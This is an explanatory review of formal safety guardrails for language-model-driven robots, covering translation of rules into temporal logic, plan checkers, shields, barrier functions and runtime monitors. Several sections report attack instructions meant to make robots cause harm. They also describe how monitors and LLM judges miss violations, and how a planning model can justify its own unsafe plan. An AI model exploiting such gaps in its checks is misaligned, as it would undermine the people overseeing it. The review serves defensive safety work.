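Translation into LTL gets less accurate as the formulas get more complicated. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) generated 897 distinct formulas at random, converted them into English and asked models to translate them back into LTL. Without examples in the prompt, Opus 4.7 wrote an equivalent formula 67.7% of the time and GPT-5.5 62.8% of the time. The largest formulas had 80 operators and propositions, while the microwave rule has five, so the models would probably do better on simple household prohibitions.

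However, those tests used placeholders such as "prop_1". When Bayat and colleagues replaced the placeholders with coloured regions on a robot's map, Opus 4.7's score fell to 48.4%. The later stages of their system were far more reliable, finding a controller for 97.3% of the correctly translated requirements that the system could process. Every controller satisfied its formula.

Automatic checks on a formula alone miss most errors of meaning. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes a translator for which 86.2% of the output formulas had valid syntax, could be satisfied and were not trivially true, but only 27.8% had the right meaning. At least 58% of the formulas therefore passed all three checks and were still wrong.

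### How far to trust these figures

Dantas and colleagues conclude that specification is the bottleneck in keeping agents' plans safe. They also used GRADE, a scheme from medicine, to rate the evidence for nine of the field's main claims. They rated the evidence for two claims Moderate and for the other seven Very Low, a grade that means further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. One of those seven claims is that blocking unsafe actions can leave very few tasks completed safely.

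The Planetarium range of 24.8% to 34.2% also received a Very Low rating, partly because it comes from a single benchmark. Rosa and colleagues' results support that caution. The claim that models write LTL with valid syntax more than 90% of the time received a Moderate rating, but it doesn't hold in every test either. *NeuroNL2LTL* reports a rate of 67.4% for GPT-4o without examples.

Dantas and colleagues disclose several weaknesses in their review. One person did the original screening. When three of them repeated the search in September 2026, they agreed that the first search had missed ten eligible studies it should have found, and that three papers already in the review, all about translating English into temporal logic, did not meet its criteria. Dantas and colleagues also started every grade at High, although GRADE starts observational studies at Low. Under GRADE's rule, the two Moderate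 grades would drop to Low.

### Reducing mistranslation

One remedy is to restrict the model to a set of ready-made formula patterns. NL2LTL, a Python package that Dantas and colleagues describe, has a language model match each instruction to one of these patterns. The formulas have correct syntax and each pattern has a known meaning, but the model can still choose the wrong pattern, and some rules won't fit any of them.

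In another tool, nl2spec, the model prompts the user to clarify ambiguous requirements. This works only if the model detects the ambiguity and the user knows the answer. According to Dantas and colleagues, errors of meaning persist even with such dialogues when requirements are new or ambiguous. Some requirements are too garbled to translate. *LTLGuard* (2026) reports one in nl2spec's own set of hard examples that includes the words "if is exceeds, it allow two timestamps to recover". Its meaning remained unclear even with the reference formula available.

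Hierarchical semantic decomposition breaks a complex requirement into simpler parts. This should help because accuracy falls as formulas grow, and Dantas and colleagues report that it reduces errors but does not eliminate them. The parts can still be combined incorrectly when they depend on each other. For example, in "After a spill, don't use the stove until someone has wiped it", the prohibition applies only after a spill. A model could translate both halves correctly but join them with "and", producing a rule that requires a spill to happen.

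Wu and colleagues choose a formula for each command by voting. A model paraphrases the command 20 times, a trained translator writes 10 formulas for each paraphrase, and a program groups the 200 formulas by meaning and keeps the largest group. In their example, the command is to visit B in the step right after A. One paraphrase changes this to visiting A and then B at any later time, and the resulting formula is outvoted. Voting removes occasional errors like this, but if the model misreads a command most of the time, voting selects the wrong meaning. Similarly, when one model writes both a controller's code and the property used to check it, the same misreading can appear in both and escape the check.

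Bayat and colleagues ask the user to confirm the formula. An ordinary program turns it back into English using fixed phrases, so the user doesn't have to read logic. But for the faulty formula ¬running U ¬metal, the program would produce something like "the microwave is not running until there is no metal inside", which many people would approve. Testing the formula on the plan that heats the spoon would expose the mistake, because the plan would pass.

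### When the sensors miss the metal

A correct formula can still fail to protect anyone if its propositions have the wrong values. The checker relies on other software to compute the value of "metal", perhaps from a camera image. If the soup hides the spoon, that value is "no" in every state, including state 4 of the unsafe plan. The formula is then true, so the checker reports no violation and the microwave runs with the spoon inside.

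Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction, meaning that an if-then rule holds only because its condition is never true. The rule can be written equivalently as G(metal → ¬running), which restricts the microwave only when "metal" is true. If the robot never detects metal, the opposite rule, G(metal → running), also holds. Engineers can therefore check a recording of the robot at work against both formulas. If it satisfies both, "metal" was never true in the recording, which provides no evidence that the robot would respond correctly to metal. Engineers can also put a spoon in an unplugged microwave and see whether the value of "metal" changes.

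This kind of grounding failure is separate from the one Bayat and colleagues measured. Their score of 48.4% reflects how often the model combined the right logic with the right names for places on the map, and it would have been the same with perfect sensors. Perception errors are an additional source of failure. DESPITE avoids them by stating in the task that a child is near the table, whereas a robot in a kitchen has to detect the child. Rules written for a particular scene, as in RoboGuard, also depend on the robot's description of that scene.

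One way to reduce the risk is to require positive evidence of safety:

G(running → confirmed_clear)

Here "confirmed_clear" is true only if the robot has inspected the bowl and found no metal. If the camera is blocked or the detector crashes, the proposition stays false and the robot is not allowed to start the microwave, so it will refuse to heat some harmless meals. The rule also does not protect against a detector that wrongly classifies the bowl as clear.

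## Checking robot plans before they run

Once engineers have written a safety rule as a formula, a program can check a robot's plan against it before the robot moves. Several research groups have built systems that do this for language-model planners. The systems differ mainly in who writes the formulas and what happens to a plan that breaks one.

### Checking a plan by hand

The checker usually turns the formula into an automaton, which is a set of states with rules for moving from one to another. Safety Chip, an early system that Yang, Raman and colleagues described in *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023), gives a household robot the rule that it must enter the living room before the bathroom. In LTL this is ¬bathroom U living_room, and three states are enough to check it:

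- Waiting: the robot has entered neither room.
- Satisfied: the robot entered the living room first.
- Violated: the robot entered the bathroom first.

To check that a robot enters the living room before the bathroom, an automaton starts in "waiting". Entering the living room moves it to "satisfied", entering the bathroom moves it to "violated", and entering any other room changes nothing. Both "satisfied" and "violated" are permanent. *MANIGUARD* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, also uses a separate automaton for each rule, with a permanent violation state, so a failed check identifies the broken rule.

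Yang and colleagues add a second rule that the robot must enter the bedroom before the living room. The robot starts in the kitchen and has to reach the toilet. A plan that goes straight to the bathroom puts the first automaton into its "violated" state. One that starts with the living room satisfies the first rule but breaks the second. The plan in the table satisfies both rules.

| Step | Room entered | Living room before bathroom | Bedroom before living room |
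|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start in kitchen) | waiting | waiting |
| 1 | bedroom | waiting | satisfied |
| 2 | living room | satisfied | satisfied |
| 3 | bathroom | satisfied | satisfied |

If the robot stayed in the kitchen, both automata would remain in "waiting", and the checker would reject the plan because "until" requires the second event to happen.

Checking a finished plan is fast, even if the plan is long, because each step needs only one lookup per rule. Searching every plan a robot might produce takes far longer, because the possible combinations multiply. Dantas and colleagues found no study that had used model checking on realistic tasks with hundreds of actions. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a way to limit the search by checking short robot programs separately and then proving that, under stated assumptions, combinations of them also obey the rules.

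### Safety Chip: remove the action and explain why

In Safety Chip, a person writes the rules in English, a language model translates them into linear temporal logic (LTL), and an expert checks the formulas. The system compiles their conjunction into an automaton. The planner, GPT-4 in the tests, proposes one action at a time, and the system removes any action that would break a rule or leave no way to finish the plan without breaking one.

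Removing the rejected action gives the planner no new information, so it's likely to propose something similar again. Safety Chip therefore sends a language model the rules, the rejected action and the facts that the action would have changed, and asks for an explanation. It then adds the explanation to the planner's prompt as an error message. A bad explanation may waste time, but it can't let an unsafe action through, because only the automaton determines which actions are allowed.

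Yang and colleagues tested the system in simulated homes on 20 tasks, with one to five rules at a time. When GPT-4 received the rules as English text in its prompt, it obeyed them in 56% of runs. With Safety Chip and expert-checked formulas, it obeyed them in every run and completed 98% of the tasks.

The perfect safety score follows almost directly from the design, because the automaton that blocked actions also defined what counted as a violation, and the simulator supplied the true state of every object. The 98% completion rate is more informative, since a checker can be safe by blocking everything. Without the expert's check, the safety rate fell to 84% and the completion rate to 76% on navigation tasks. On tasks that also involved handling objects, the rates fell to 94% and 88%. A wrong formula can therefore let a violation through or block a harmless plan.

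The researchers also ran two tasks on Spot, a four-legged robot, with up to ten rules. With more than five rules, GPT-4 given only the English text never followed them all, while Safety Chip still prevented every violation. In three further tests where the rules contradicted the task, Safety Chip stopped the robot, but the planners without it broke the rules. Newer models would probably follow ten written rules more reliably than GPT-4 did in 2023, but there would still be no proof that they had.

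Safety Chip's result depends on the expert having read each formula correctly, on accurate facts about the robot's surroundings, and on accurate predictions of what each action will change. Yang and colleagues state the last two assumptions, and for the Spot tests they also assumed no mechanical failures.

### SELP: stop the planner from generating the action

Experts in temporal logic aren't available to write a formula for every household command, so in SELP, Wu and colleagues chose each formula by a vote among 200 candidates. Voting raised the share of correct formulas from 88.4% to 98.0% for drone commands and from 87.4% to 95.2% for commands to a robot arm sorting blocks.

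SELP then applies the winning formula while the planner is generating the plan. In one example, the planner has written "Goto" and gives landmark A a probability of 0.75, landmark B 0.19 and landmark D 0.04, although the rule requires B before A. The automaton shows that choosing A leads to a violation, so SELP sets A's probability to zero and rescales the others. B rises to 0.76, and the planner picks it. This method, called constrained decoding, avoids Safety Chip's rounds of explanation and replanning.

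The automaton can also rule out a step that breaks no rule yet but makes the task impossible to finish. Suppose a drone must visit the blue, black and orange rooms but may not enter the black or orange room after the blue one. Going to the blue room first is allowed, but the drone could then never visit the other two. SELP blocks that first step because no path leads from it to an accepting state, where the whole formula holds.

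An automaton enforces rules but does not rank plans by speed. Wu and colleagues therefore trained the planner, a small model called Llama 2 7B, on the fastest safe plans they had found by search. They tested SELP on 500 tasks for drones and 500 for the arm. They counted a plan as safe if it finished the task and obeyed every rule in the command.

| Method | Safe plans, drone (%) | Safe plans, arm (%) | Planning time, drone (s) | Planning time, arm (s) |
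|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 37.6 | 30.8 | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| Safety Chip | 84.4 | 73.2 | 28.1 | 52.3 |
| Exhaustive search of the automaton | 84.6 | 74.0 | 140.7 | 138.5 |
| SELP without constrained decoding | 80.8 | 69.6 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| SELP without training on plans | 77.8 | 81.4 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| SELP | 95.2 | 93.6 | 6.4 | 7.6 |

The exhaustive search scored below SELP because it often exceeded its limit of 300 seconds per task. The automata were large, averaging about 350 states and more than 20,000 transitions. Training the planner helped because a planner that already tends to propose good steps needs fewer corrections. Training also shortened the drone's flights from 968 simulated time steps to 582.

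All of SELP's drone plans visited every required location, so the 4.8% that counted as unsafe must have broken a rule. Constrained decoding should allow that only if the formula was wrong, so the system's safety depends most on the vote that chooses the formula. SELP also relies on the user to state every rule that matters. If someone asks for a knife on the table and doesn't mention the child beside it, SELP has no rule to protect the child.

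### RoboGuard: write the rules for the room

In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) tried to supply the missing rules automatically. Their system, RoboGuard, starts with three general rules: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and avoid areas that might be hazardous. A language model receives these rules, a list of the robot's possible actions and a map of the places and objects around it. It writes LTL formulas for that scene, such as one that forbids driving to a spot where a person is standing. This model never receives the user's instruction, so the instruction can't influence the formulas.

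In the second stage, an ordinary program with no language model converts the proposed plan into a series of symbols and runs it through an automaton built from the formulas. Ravichandran and colleagues call this stage control synthesis, meaning that it constructs behaviour from a specification, and describe it as following the proposed plan as closely as safety permits. However, the algorithm in their paper either passes the plan unchanged or replaces it with the safety specification.

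The researchers tested RoboGuard with instructions meant to make the robot cause harm. In simulation, the unprotected planner carried out 92.3% of the unsafe plans in the hardest standard test, and RoboGuard reduced this to 2.3%. On a wheeled robot, the rate fell from 100% to zero in tests with 35 instructions. The robot completed all ten safe tasks with and without RoboGuard, but ten tasks are too few to show that RoboGuard rarely interferes with ordinary work. A guard that wrongly blocked one safe task in ten would have about a one-in-three chance of allowing all ten.

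Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the second stage never approves a plan that violates the formulas. The proof doesn't cover errors in the formulas, which caused the failures. For example, the model sometimes missed a rule about the order of events or failed to recognise that a hammer could injure someone. When the researchers removed the step in which the model reasons in words before writing the formulas, the rate of unsafe plans in an office building rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

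RoboGuard also depends on an accurate map. In one test the map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard set no rule about people and let the robot explore. Once the robot detected someone, RoboGuard wrote a new rule and stopped it from driving into them. If the detector had missed that person, RoboGuard's rules would have allowed the collision.

### SafeGate: check the command before planning

In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026), Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues argue that a robot should check some commands for safety before planning anything. Their system, SafeGate, first uses a language model to look for hazards in the task, the surroundings and the person the robot is serving. For each, the model considers physical injury, psychological harm, the robot's own limits and any danger the action might leave behind.

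SafeGate then matches each hazard to a template from a library that the researchers wrote, drawing on ISO 13482, a safety standard for personal care robots. A template contains the conditions that would prevent the harm. A fixed set of rules uses the matches to make one of three decisions:

- Reject the command if it involves a severe hazard that no condition can prevent.
- Defer to a person if important information is missing, if a hazard has no template, or if the model is unsure about a critical hazard.
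- Authorise the command otherwise.

A user might ask a robot to take a bottle from the fridge to a person in the bedroom. The command breaks no obvious rule, but the user hasn't said what is in the bottle or who will drink from it. SafeGate can stop and ask for these details, whereas a checker that can only approve or reject has to decide without them.

For an authorised command, SafeGate combines the matched templates into a task contract. The contract lists conditions that must always hold, conditions that must hold before a particular action, and conditions that should stop the robot immediately. For a hot drink, it might require the cup to stay upright throughout and an adult to be present before the robot hands over the drink. A program simulates the plan step by step, keeping track of objects, doors, power switches and distances to people, and checks every condition. If the planner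 can't repair a failed plan within a fixed number of attempts, SafeGate rejects the command.

Obi and colleagues tested the command check on 230 written tasks. SafeGate accepted 92.8% of the safe commands and none of the 100 unsafe ones. SELP accepted 85.5% of the safe commands and 26% of the unsafe ones, and RoboGuard accepted 74.7% of the safe commands and 39% of the unsafe ones. The comparison with SELP is somewhat unfair, because Wu and colleagues built it to follow a user's rules, not to decide whether a command is acceptable.

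When prompted to accept, reject or ask about each command, GPT-4o also accepted none of the unsafe ones. But it accepted only 51.8% of the safe ones, so SafeGate's extra structure helped mainly by blocking fewer harmless commands. SafeGate did worse on ambiguous commands, where the right response was to ask. It asked about only 28.3% of them, compared with 91.3% for GPT-4o, and Obi and colleagues acknowledge that this part needs more work.

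SafeGate accepted none of the 100 unsafe commands, which is encouraging, but its true error rate could still be meaningful. A system that accepts 3% of unsafe commands would accept none out of 100 about 5% of the time. In a further test, SafeGate blocked all 30 hazardous tasks in a simulated home, but that set contained no safe tasks, so a system that refused everything would have done equally well. The researchers report only qualitative results for the contracts on a real robot.

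SafeGate's fixed rules can act only on hazards that the language model identifies, so a hazard the model misses gets no template and no contract. The templates must also be correct. When none fits, SafeGate prompts the user to write one, and a person at home may know little about specifying a safe distance from a hot pan.

### RuleGraph: keep the safe part of a request

Rejecting a whole command because part of it is unsafe can prevent a lot of harmless work. Suppose someone asks a robot to put an oven mitt on the counter and to leave the oven running with its door open. The robot should move the mitt and leave the oven alone. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026) calls this safe task completion and introduces a system called RuleGraph to do it.

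RuleGraph splits the instruction into parts and has a language model judge each part in the context of the whole. If parts that are harmless separately would be dangerous together, the system removes as few of them as it can to break the combination. It turns the remaining parts into a goal and selects the safety rules that apply.

The planner then writes a separate plan for each rule. A simulator checks that each plan is physically possible, and a language model judges whether the plan obeys its rule. If it doesn't, the planner tries again, up to a maximum of seven attempts. RuleGraph then combines the plans in pairs, writing a new plan for each pair that has to satisfy both sets of rules, and repeats this until one plan satisfies them all. The judge never receives the planner's explanation of why a plan is safe, so a persuasive explanation can't lead it to approve a bad plan.

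Taheri and colleagues wrote 97 long instructions, most of which mixed a harmful request with ordinary ones. Handling a mixed instruction correctly meant completing every safe part and nothing else. RuleGraph handled 83.5% of the 97 instructions correctly and produced no harmful plans. RoboGuard handled 16.5% correctly, and SafePlan, another checker that judges an instruction as a whole, handled 19.6%. RuleGraph also completed all 40 instructions in a separate, harmless set.

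The graph accounts for less than half of the improvement. When the researchers gave all the rules to a single planner and judge but kept the other stages, the system still handled 67.0% of the instructions correctly, and 2.1% of its plans were harmful. The rest of the improvement seems to come from splitting up the instruction and planning only for the safe parts. The graph also requires more calls to a language model than RoboGuard's check, which needs one. With three rules and three different plans, the graph needs at least five rounds of planning and judging, or ten calls, in addition to the earlier stages.

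RuleGraph keeps its rules in ordinary English, which avoids translation errors like the one RoboGuard made in the oven example. RoboGuard's model generated G ¬switchoff(oven), which forbids turning the oven off. The automaton enforced this formula correctly, and the dangerous plan passed. But RuleGraph has no automaton, so its safety depends on language models to divide the instruction, choose the rules and judge the plans. Taheri and colleagues don't claim that it would stop every harmful instruction.

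### Why RoboGuard's scores differ so much

Three research groups have now tested RoboGuard, with very different results.

| Test | Unsafe cases that got through | Result on safe or mixed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ravichandran and colleagues, simulation | 2.3% | completed all 10 safe tasks |
| Taheri and colleagues, same 70 harmful behaviours | 5.7% | not tested |
| Taheri and colleagues, 97 long instructions | 9.3% | handled 16.5% of all instructions correctly |
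| Obi and colleagues, written commands | 39% | accepted 74.7% of safe commands |
| Obi and colleagues, 30 simulated hazards | 93.3% | not tested |

Groups presenting rival systems ran all but the first test, and they may not have configured RoboGuard as carefully as its developers would. But the type of hazard probably matters more. RoboGuard's developers tested it on behaviours that its three general rules clearly forbid, such as colliding with someone. Two-thirds of Obi and colleagues' simulated hazards came from missing information or a danger that the action left behind, and RoboGuard let all of those through. A low failure rate in one test is therefore weak evidence about hazards the rules don't mention.

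### Using a language model as the judge

A developer can skip the formulas and ask a second language model to judge the plan. This is much easier to set up, and the judge can object to problems for which nobody has written a rule. *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues, 2025) measured how many errors such a judge finds. The study used 100 recordings of people carrying out household tasks in a simulator, in which annotators had marked unnecessary, contradictory and missing steps. The judge listed errors and a planner corrected them, repeating until the judge had no more objections or five rounds were complete.

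The best combination, with OpenAI's o4-mini as the judge and DeepSeek-R1 as the planner, found 90% of the errors, but one in five of the judge's objections was wrong. When DeepSeek-R1 was the judge, nearly all its objections were right, but it found only 62% to 68% of the errors. Gemini 2.5 balanced the two better, finding 84% to 89% of the errors with few false objections. A simple rule-based program found 22%.

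These figures measure the tidiness of plans more than their safety. A typical error was picking up a remote control during a cooking task, and the study doesn't show whether the same judges would notice a knife within a child's reach. Even if they found 90% of such dangers, one in ten would remain. More rounds don't necessarily help, because the process stops as soon as the judge has no objections, so an error it overlooked gets no further review. The process settled within three rounds in 96.5% of cases, which shows that the judge had no objections left but not that the plan was correct.

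An automaton always gives the same answer for the same plan and formula, and anyone can trace a rejection to the step that caused it. A language model's verdict isn't tied to a definition of safety in this way, and it may change with the wording of the plan. Dantas and colleagues also warn that a model that writes an unsafe plan can justify it when asked to review its own work. High recall on past plans is useful evidence, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will judge the next plan correctly.

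Some designs combine the two approaches. One method that Dantas and colleagues review uses LTL to guide a language model as it checks a plan five actions at a time. This keeps each question short, but the model could miss a burner turned on twenty actions earlier. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) describes training a small neural network to imitate a formal checker. The network scales better, but its reliability depends on how well the training examples cover the plans it will check.

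### What happens between approved actions

A plan check can only cover what appears in the plan. "Pick up the cup" may satisfy every rule even though the robot's elbow will knock over a glass. In *Safe Planner*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on simulated collisions to predict from camera images how risky each skill would be with each object. Their system ranks the options from safest to riskiest and gives the ranking to the planner in words. In the most cluttered scene, this reduced the average number of collisions from 10.6 to 6.2. Collisions can still happen because the planner may choose a risky option or the prediction may be wrong.

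A checker may also approve "go to the kitchen" for a mobile robot whose navigation software then picks a route through a room the robot must not enter. *GARV* (2026) uses a map to check the possible routes between approved actions and returns either a certificate of safety or a route that breaks a rule. If the robot can be made to follow a particular route, *GARV* also looks for the most efficient safe route that keeps the same actions in the same order. The certificate applies only to the map and rules used in the check, so it doesn't account for someone stepping into the corridor after the robot has set off.

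## Enforcing constraints while the machine is running

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) argues for checking an agent as it works, because danger can grow over time even if no single action is wrong when the agent takes it. In the paper's example, a household robot is boiling water for dinner when someone asks it to fetch a package from the front porch. Each plan could pass a check on its own, since cooking is safe while the robot stays in the kitchen and the trip is safe if the stove is off. Together, they can break the rule that the robot must not leave the kitchen for more than 10 minutes with the stove on.

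An approved plan is safe only under the conditions assumed when it was checked. Those conditions can change when a new request arrives, a child walks in, or a cup slips in the gripper. A program running alongside the robot can check current sensor readings against the rules. The program is called a runtime monitor if it only reports or stops violations, and a shield if it replaces unsafe actions with safe ones.

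### Shields as a game

Rodríguez and Sánchez built a shield for a simulated four-legged robot in *SafeTap*, a paper for the 2026 conference on Principles of Knowledge Representation and Reasoning (KR). Claude Sonnet 4.5 translates each command, such as "trot slowly and turn left", into 17 bits that set the gait, foot contacts, speed (from 0 to 15), turning and posture. Another 20 bits describe the terrain, slope, obstacles, wind, battery and any disturbance. Fifty times a second, the shield reads both sets of bits and either passes the command or substitutes a safe one. One of its rules limits speed on slippery ground:

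G(terrain = slippery → speed ≤ 3)

A command that follows the rules now may leave the robot with no acceptable command later, so checking each command against the rules isn't always enough. A solver therefore builds the shield in advance by treating the problem as a game between the environment and the controller. At each step, the environment can make any move the model permits, such as changing the terrain, and the controller responds with a command. The environment wins if the robot ever breaks a rule.

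For a rule that forbids certain states, the solver can work backwards from the set of those states. It adds every state from which some move by the environment would lead into the set however the controller replied, and repeats this until there is nothing left to add. From any state outside the final set, the controller can avoid a violation indefinitely, and the shield permits only commands that keep the robot outside it. If the starting state is in the set, no shield exists, and the engineers must relax the rules or assume more about the environment.

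Suppose a robot must not exceed speed 3 on a slippery floor, can slow down by only one speed level per step, and may find the floor turning slippery without warning. At speed 5, it could slow only to 4, which would break the rule, so the shield must keep it at 4 or below even on a dry floor. If sensors always detected ice two steps ahead, the shield could allow speeds up to 6. But a robot travelling at 6 would break the rule if the sensors missed the ice.

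Rodríguez and Sánchez ran 480 simulations of 20 seconds each. Without the shield, the robot broke the rules 495 times, or about once per run, when a person gave the commands, and 560 times when a language model did. The shield reduced both totals to zero. As with Safety Chip, this result follows almost directly from the design. Explaining the shield's corrections to the model also helped, but without the shield there were still 356 violations.

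The shield added only about 0.1 milliseconds per step, because the solver had done most of the computation beforehand. The paper also reports about 3.6 milliseconds for Claude's translation, which is surprisingly fast for a large language model. Enforcing safety slowed the robot, whose average speed level fell from about 11 to 7 on odd commands such as "Show us how nervous you are".

The guarantee holds whatever command the language model produces, but only if the rules and the model of the environment are right. Rodríguez and Sánchez assume, for example, that the slope changes by at most two levels per step, which might not hold if the robot walked off a kerb. The speed rule limits the commanded speed, which the shield can cut from 15 to 3 in one 20-millisecond step, but a real robot at a gallop couldn't slow down that quickly. They tested only in simulation and left sensor noise and the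 physics of foot contact to later work.

### Control barrier functions

A robot arm moves continuously, so a rule such as "stay 0.3 metres from the obstacle" has to take effect before the arm reaches the limit. If the arm arrives there at full speed, it's too late to stop. Engineers often handle this with a control barrier function, h, which is positive in the safe region and zero at its edge. The controller limits how fast h can fall:

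rate of change of h ≥ −γh

The constant γ sets how boldly the robot may approach the edge. For the obstacle, h = d − 0.3, where d is the distance in metres. If the obstacle is stationary and γ is 2, the robot's approach speed v, in metres per second, must satisfy:

v ≤ 2(d − 0.3)

| Distance from obstacle (m) | Highest approach speed (m/s) |
|---|---|
| 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.35 | 0.1 |
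| 0.3 | 0 |

At 0.5 metres, a request to approach at 0.3 metres per second goes through unchanged, while a request for 0.6 is cut to 0.4. In general, the controller looks for the command u closest to the requested one that still satisfies the constraint, as Khan, Andrev and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safety Aware Task Planning via Large Language Models in Robotics*:

minimise ½‖u − u_requested‖², subject to the limit on h

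This changes only the part of the motion that brings the robot closer, so the arm can still move sideways past the obstacle. An arm that starts at 0.5 metres and always approaches as fast as the limit allows has 0.2 × e^(−2t) metres left after t seconds. That's under 3 centimetres after one second, and it never reaches zero.

The calculation holds only if the robot can obey the limit. At 0.4 m/s, slowing along this curve requires a deceleration of 0.8 m/s². At 2 m/s it requires 4 m/s², which may be more than a heavily loaded robot can manage. For robots whose motors control force rather than speed, engineers use a second-order version of the constraint that also accounts for how fast h is already changing.

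Moving obstacles and sensor errors cause further problems. If a person half a metre away walks towards the robot at 1 metre per second, the robot has to back away at 0.6 metres per second to meet the constraint. If a wall blocks its way, no command will meet it. If the sensor overestimates the distance by 5 centimetres, the arm may come within 25 centimetres of the obstacle.

### Using language to define the constraint

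The controller also needs the right constraints. An ordinary collision constraint allows a robot to hold a cup of water above a laptop, because nothing collides. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds common-sense constraints against such actions, using a "semantic safety filter".

One system uses depth cameras to build a map of labelled objects, then queries a language model about how each object relates to the one the robot is holding. For a cup of water and a laptop, the model outputs three constraints: the cup must not go above the laptop, the robot should move cautiously near it, and the gripper must not rotate freely. Ordinary code turns "above" into a region by fitting a smooth shape around the laptop and extending it upwards beyond the robot's reach. A control barrier function then keeps the gripper out of that region.

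"Caution" lowers the permitted approach speed. In the earlier example, halving γ to 1 would reduce the limit at 0.5 metres from 0.4 to 0.2 metres per second. If the robot holds a dry sponge instead of a cup, it may pass over the laptop. Brunke and colleagues demonstrated the filter on an arm in a real kitchen, both when a person steered it remotely and when learned motion policies controlled it. *From Words to Safety* (2025) extends language-conditioned filtering to robot navigation.

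This design keeps the slow language model out of the fast control loop. The model chooses the constraints, and the controller enforces them at every time step. But the mathematical guarantee covers only the constraints the controller receives. If the model omits the constraint against moving water over a laptop, the controller will let a cup of water pass over it. Perception can also fail, because the system gives each object the closest label from a fixed list and could label an unusual tablet computer as a book.

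SAFER, a system by Khan and colleagues, combines barrier functions with task planning for several robots. One language model writes the plan, and another reviews it for hazards. A parser then converts the resulting constraints into barrier functions for the controllers.

Khan and colleagues tested SAFER's plans on 40 tasks, using another language model to count violations of 15 safety criteria. SAFER reduced the count, but plans by GPT-4o still averaged 17 to 20 violations per task, depending on the scene, and plans by DeepSeek-R1 averaged 6 to 13. The GPT-4o plans averaged only 12 to 22 steps, so the judging model may have overcounted. A barrier function also cannot correct some planning faults. If a plan includes a step for grabbing an object but none for putting it down, the arm can keep a safe distance from everything and still leave the job unfinished.

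### Rules with a trigger, a check and a response

Many household rules concern particular actions rather than distances. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, express such rules in three parts: an event that triggers the rule, a condition to check and a response. One rule works as follows:

- Trigger: the agent is about to pour something.
- Check: the target is not on a list of things that may get wet.
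- Response: stop.

If someone tells the robot to fill a mug and pour the water onto a laptop, the rule stops it just before it pours. The rule lists what the robot may pour water onto, such as a houseplant, so it also protects objects that nobody considered when writing the list. Instead of stopping the robot, the system could ask the user, have the language model reconsider, or carry out a predefined action.

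Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on ten categories of household hazard. The agent carried out none of the hazardous tasks with AgentSpec, compared with as many as 79% of those in a category without it. It also completed slightly fewer safe tasks, 54.3% instead of 58.6%. However, the researchers had written the rules by hand from descriptions of the risks in the test, so the result doesn't show how well the rules would work on unfamiliar hazards.

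OpenAI's o1 also wrote household rules from 25 examples. The abstract gives their precision as 95.56% and their recall as 70.96%, which would mean they missed about 29% of the hazards. But the results table gives 95.56% as the share of risky scenarios the rules caught, so it's unclear how many they missed.

The driving tests used Apollo, a driving system built from neural networks and hand-written logic, with no language model. One rule changes Apollo's settings for following, yielding and overtaking when the vehicle ahead is closer than 10 metres. With hand-written rules, Apollo obeyed the law in every run of eight scenarios. Rules written by o1 worked in five of the eight.

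A rule like this can act too late. At 50 km/h, a car covers 10 metres in about 0.7 seconds, and it needs 12 metres to stop even when braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared. If the vehicle ahead is stationary, the car needs an earlier warning.

### Predicting a violation

ProbGuard is meant to provide that warning by estimating how likely the agent is to break a rule later. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues record the agent at work, reduce each moment to a few yes-or-no facts, and count how often one combination of facts follows another. In the stove example, when the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off, it turned the stove on in 31 of 184 recorded transitions, or about 17%. These frequencies form a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. ProbGuard uses the chain to calculate the probability that the agent will stay safe, and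 intervenes if that probability falls below a chosen threshold.

Suppose the stove is on and the robot is in the kitchen. At the next step, it turns the stove off 70% of the time, which ends the danger, and leaves the kitchen 30% of the time. Once away, it returns in time 60% of the time and stays away too long 40% of the time. Let p be the probability of staying safe from the kitchen and q the probability once the robot has left:

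p = 0.7 + 0.3q

q = 0.6p

Solving these gives p ≈ 0.85 and q ≈ 0.51. With a threshold of 0.7, the monitor would intervene when the robot left the kitchen. With a threshold of 0.9, it would intervene as soon as the stove was on, which would make cooking almost impossible.

The household tests show the same trade-off. The agent used GPT-4o mini, and the monitor either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt.

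| Response | Threshold | Unsafe (%) | Completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.63 | 59.38 |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17 | 48.96 |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35 | 41.14 |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20 | 20.31 |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60 | 10.42 |
| Warn the model | 0.9 | 14.07 | 47.74 |

Warning the model reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% compared with no monitor. The model completed about as many tasks with warnings as with stopping at a threshold of 0.3, with half the unsafe behaviour. But it could ignore the warning, and in at least 38% of the runs it neither behaved unsafely nor completed the task.

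In driving, the researchers again monitored Apollo rather than a language model. At a threshold of 0.3, ProbGuard raised no false alarms in six safe scenarios and warned of every violation in seven others. The warnings came 0.01 to 15.84 seconds ahead, and three came less than a second ahead. Since the calculation takes about 0.1 seconds, the shortest warning would be useless in practice. Raising the threshold to 0.7 lengthened the longest warning to 38.66 seconds but caused a false alarm in every safe scenario. The researchers did not measure whether Apollo could avoid the violation after a warning.

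The probabilities are also rough, because each Markov chain came from only 30 recorded runs. According to the researchers' analysis, a driving model would need between 185 and 1,016 runs to estimate the probability to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. More runs wouldn't help if the chosen facts left out something important, such as how full the pot is.

### From blocked actions to safe success

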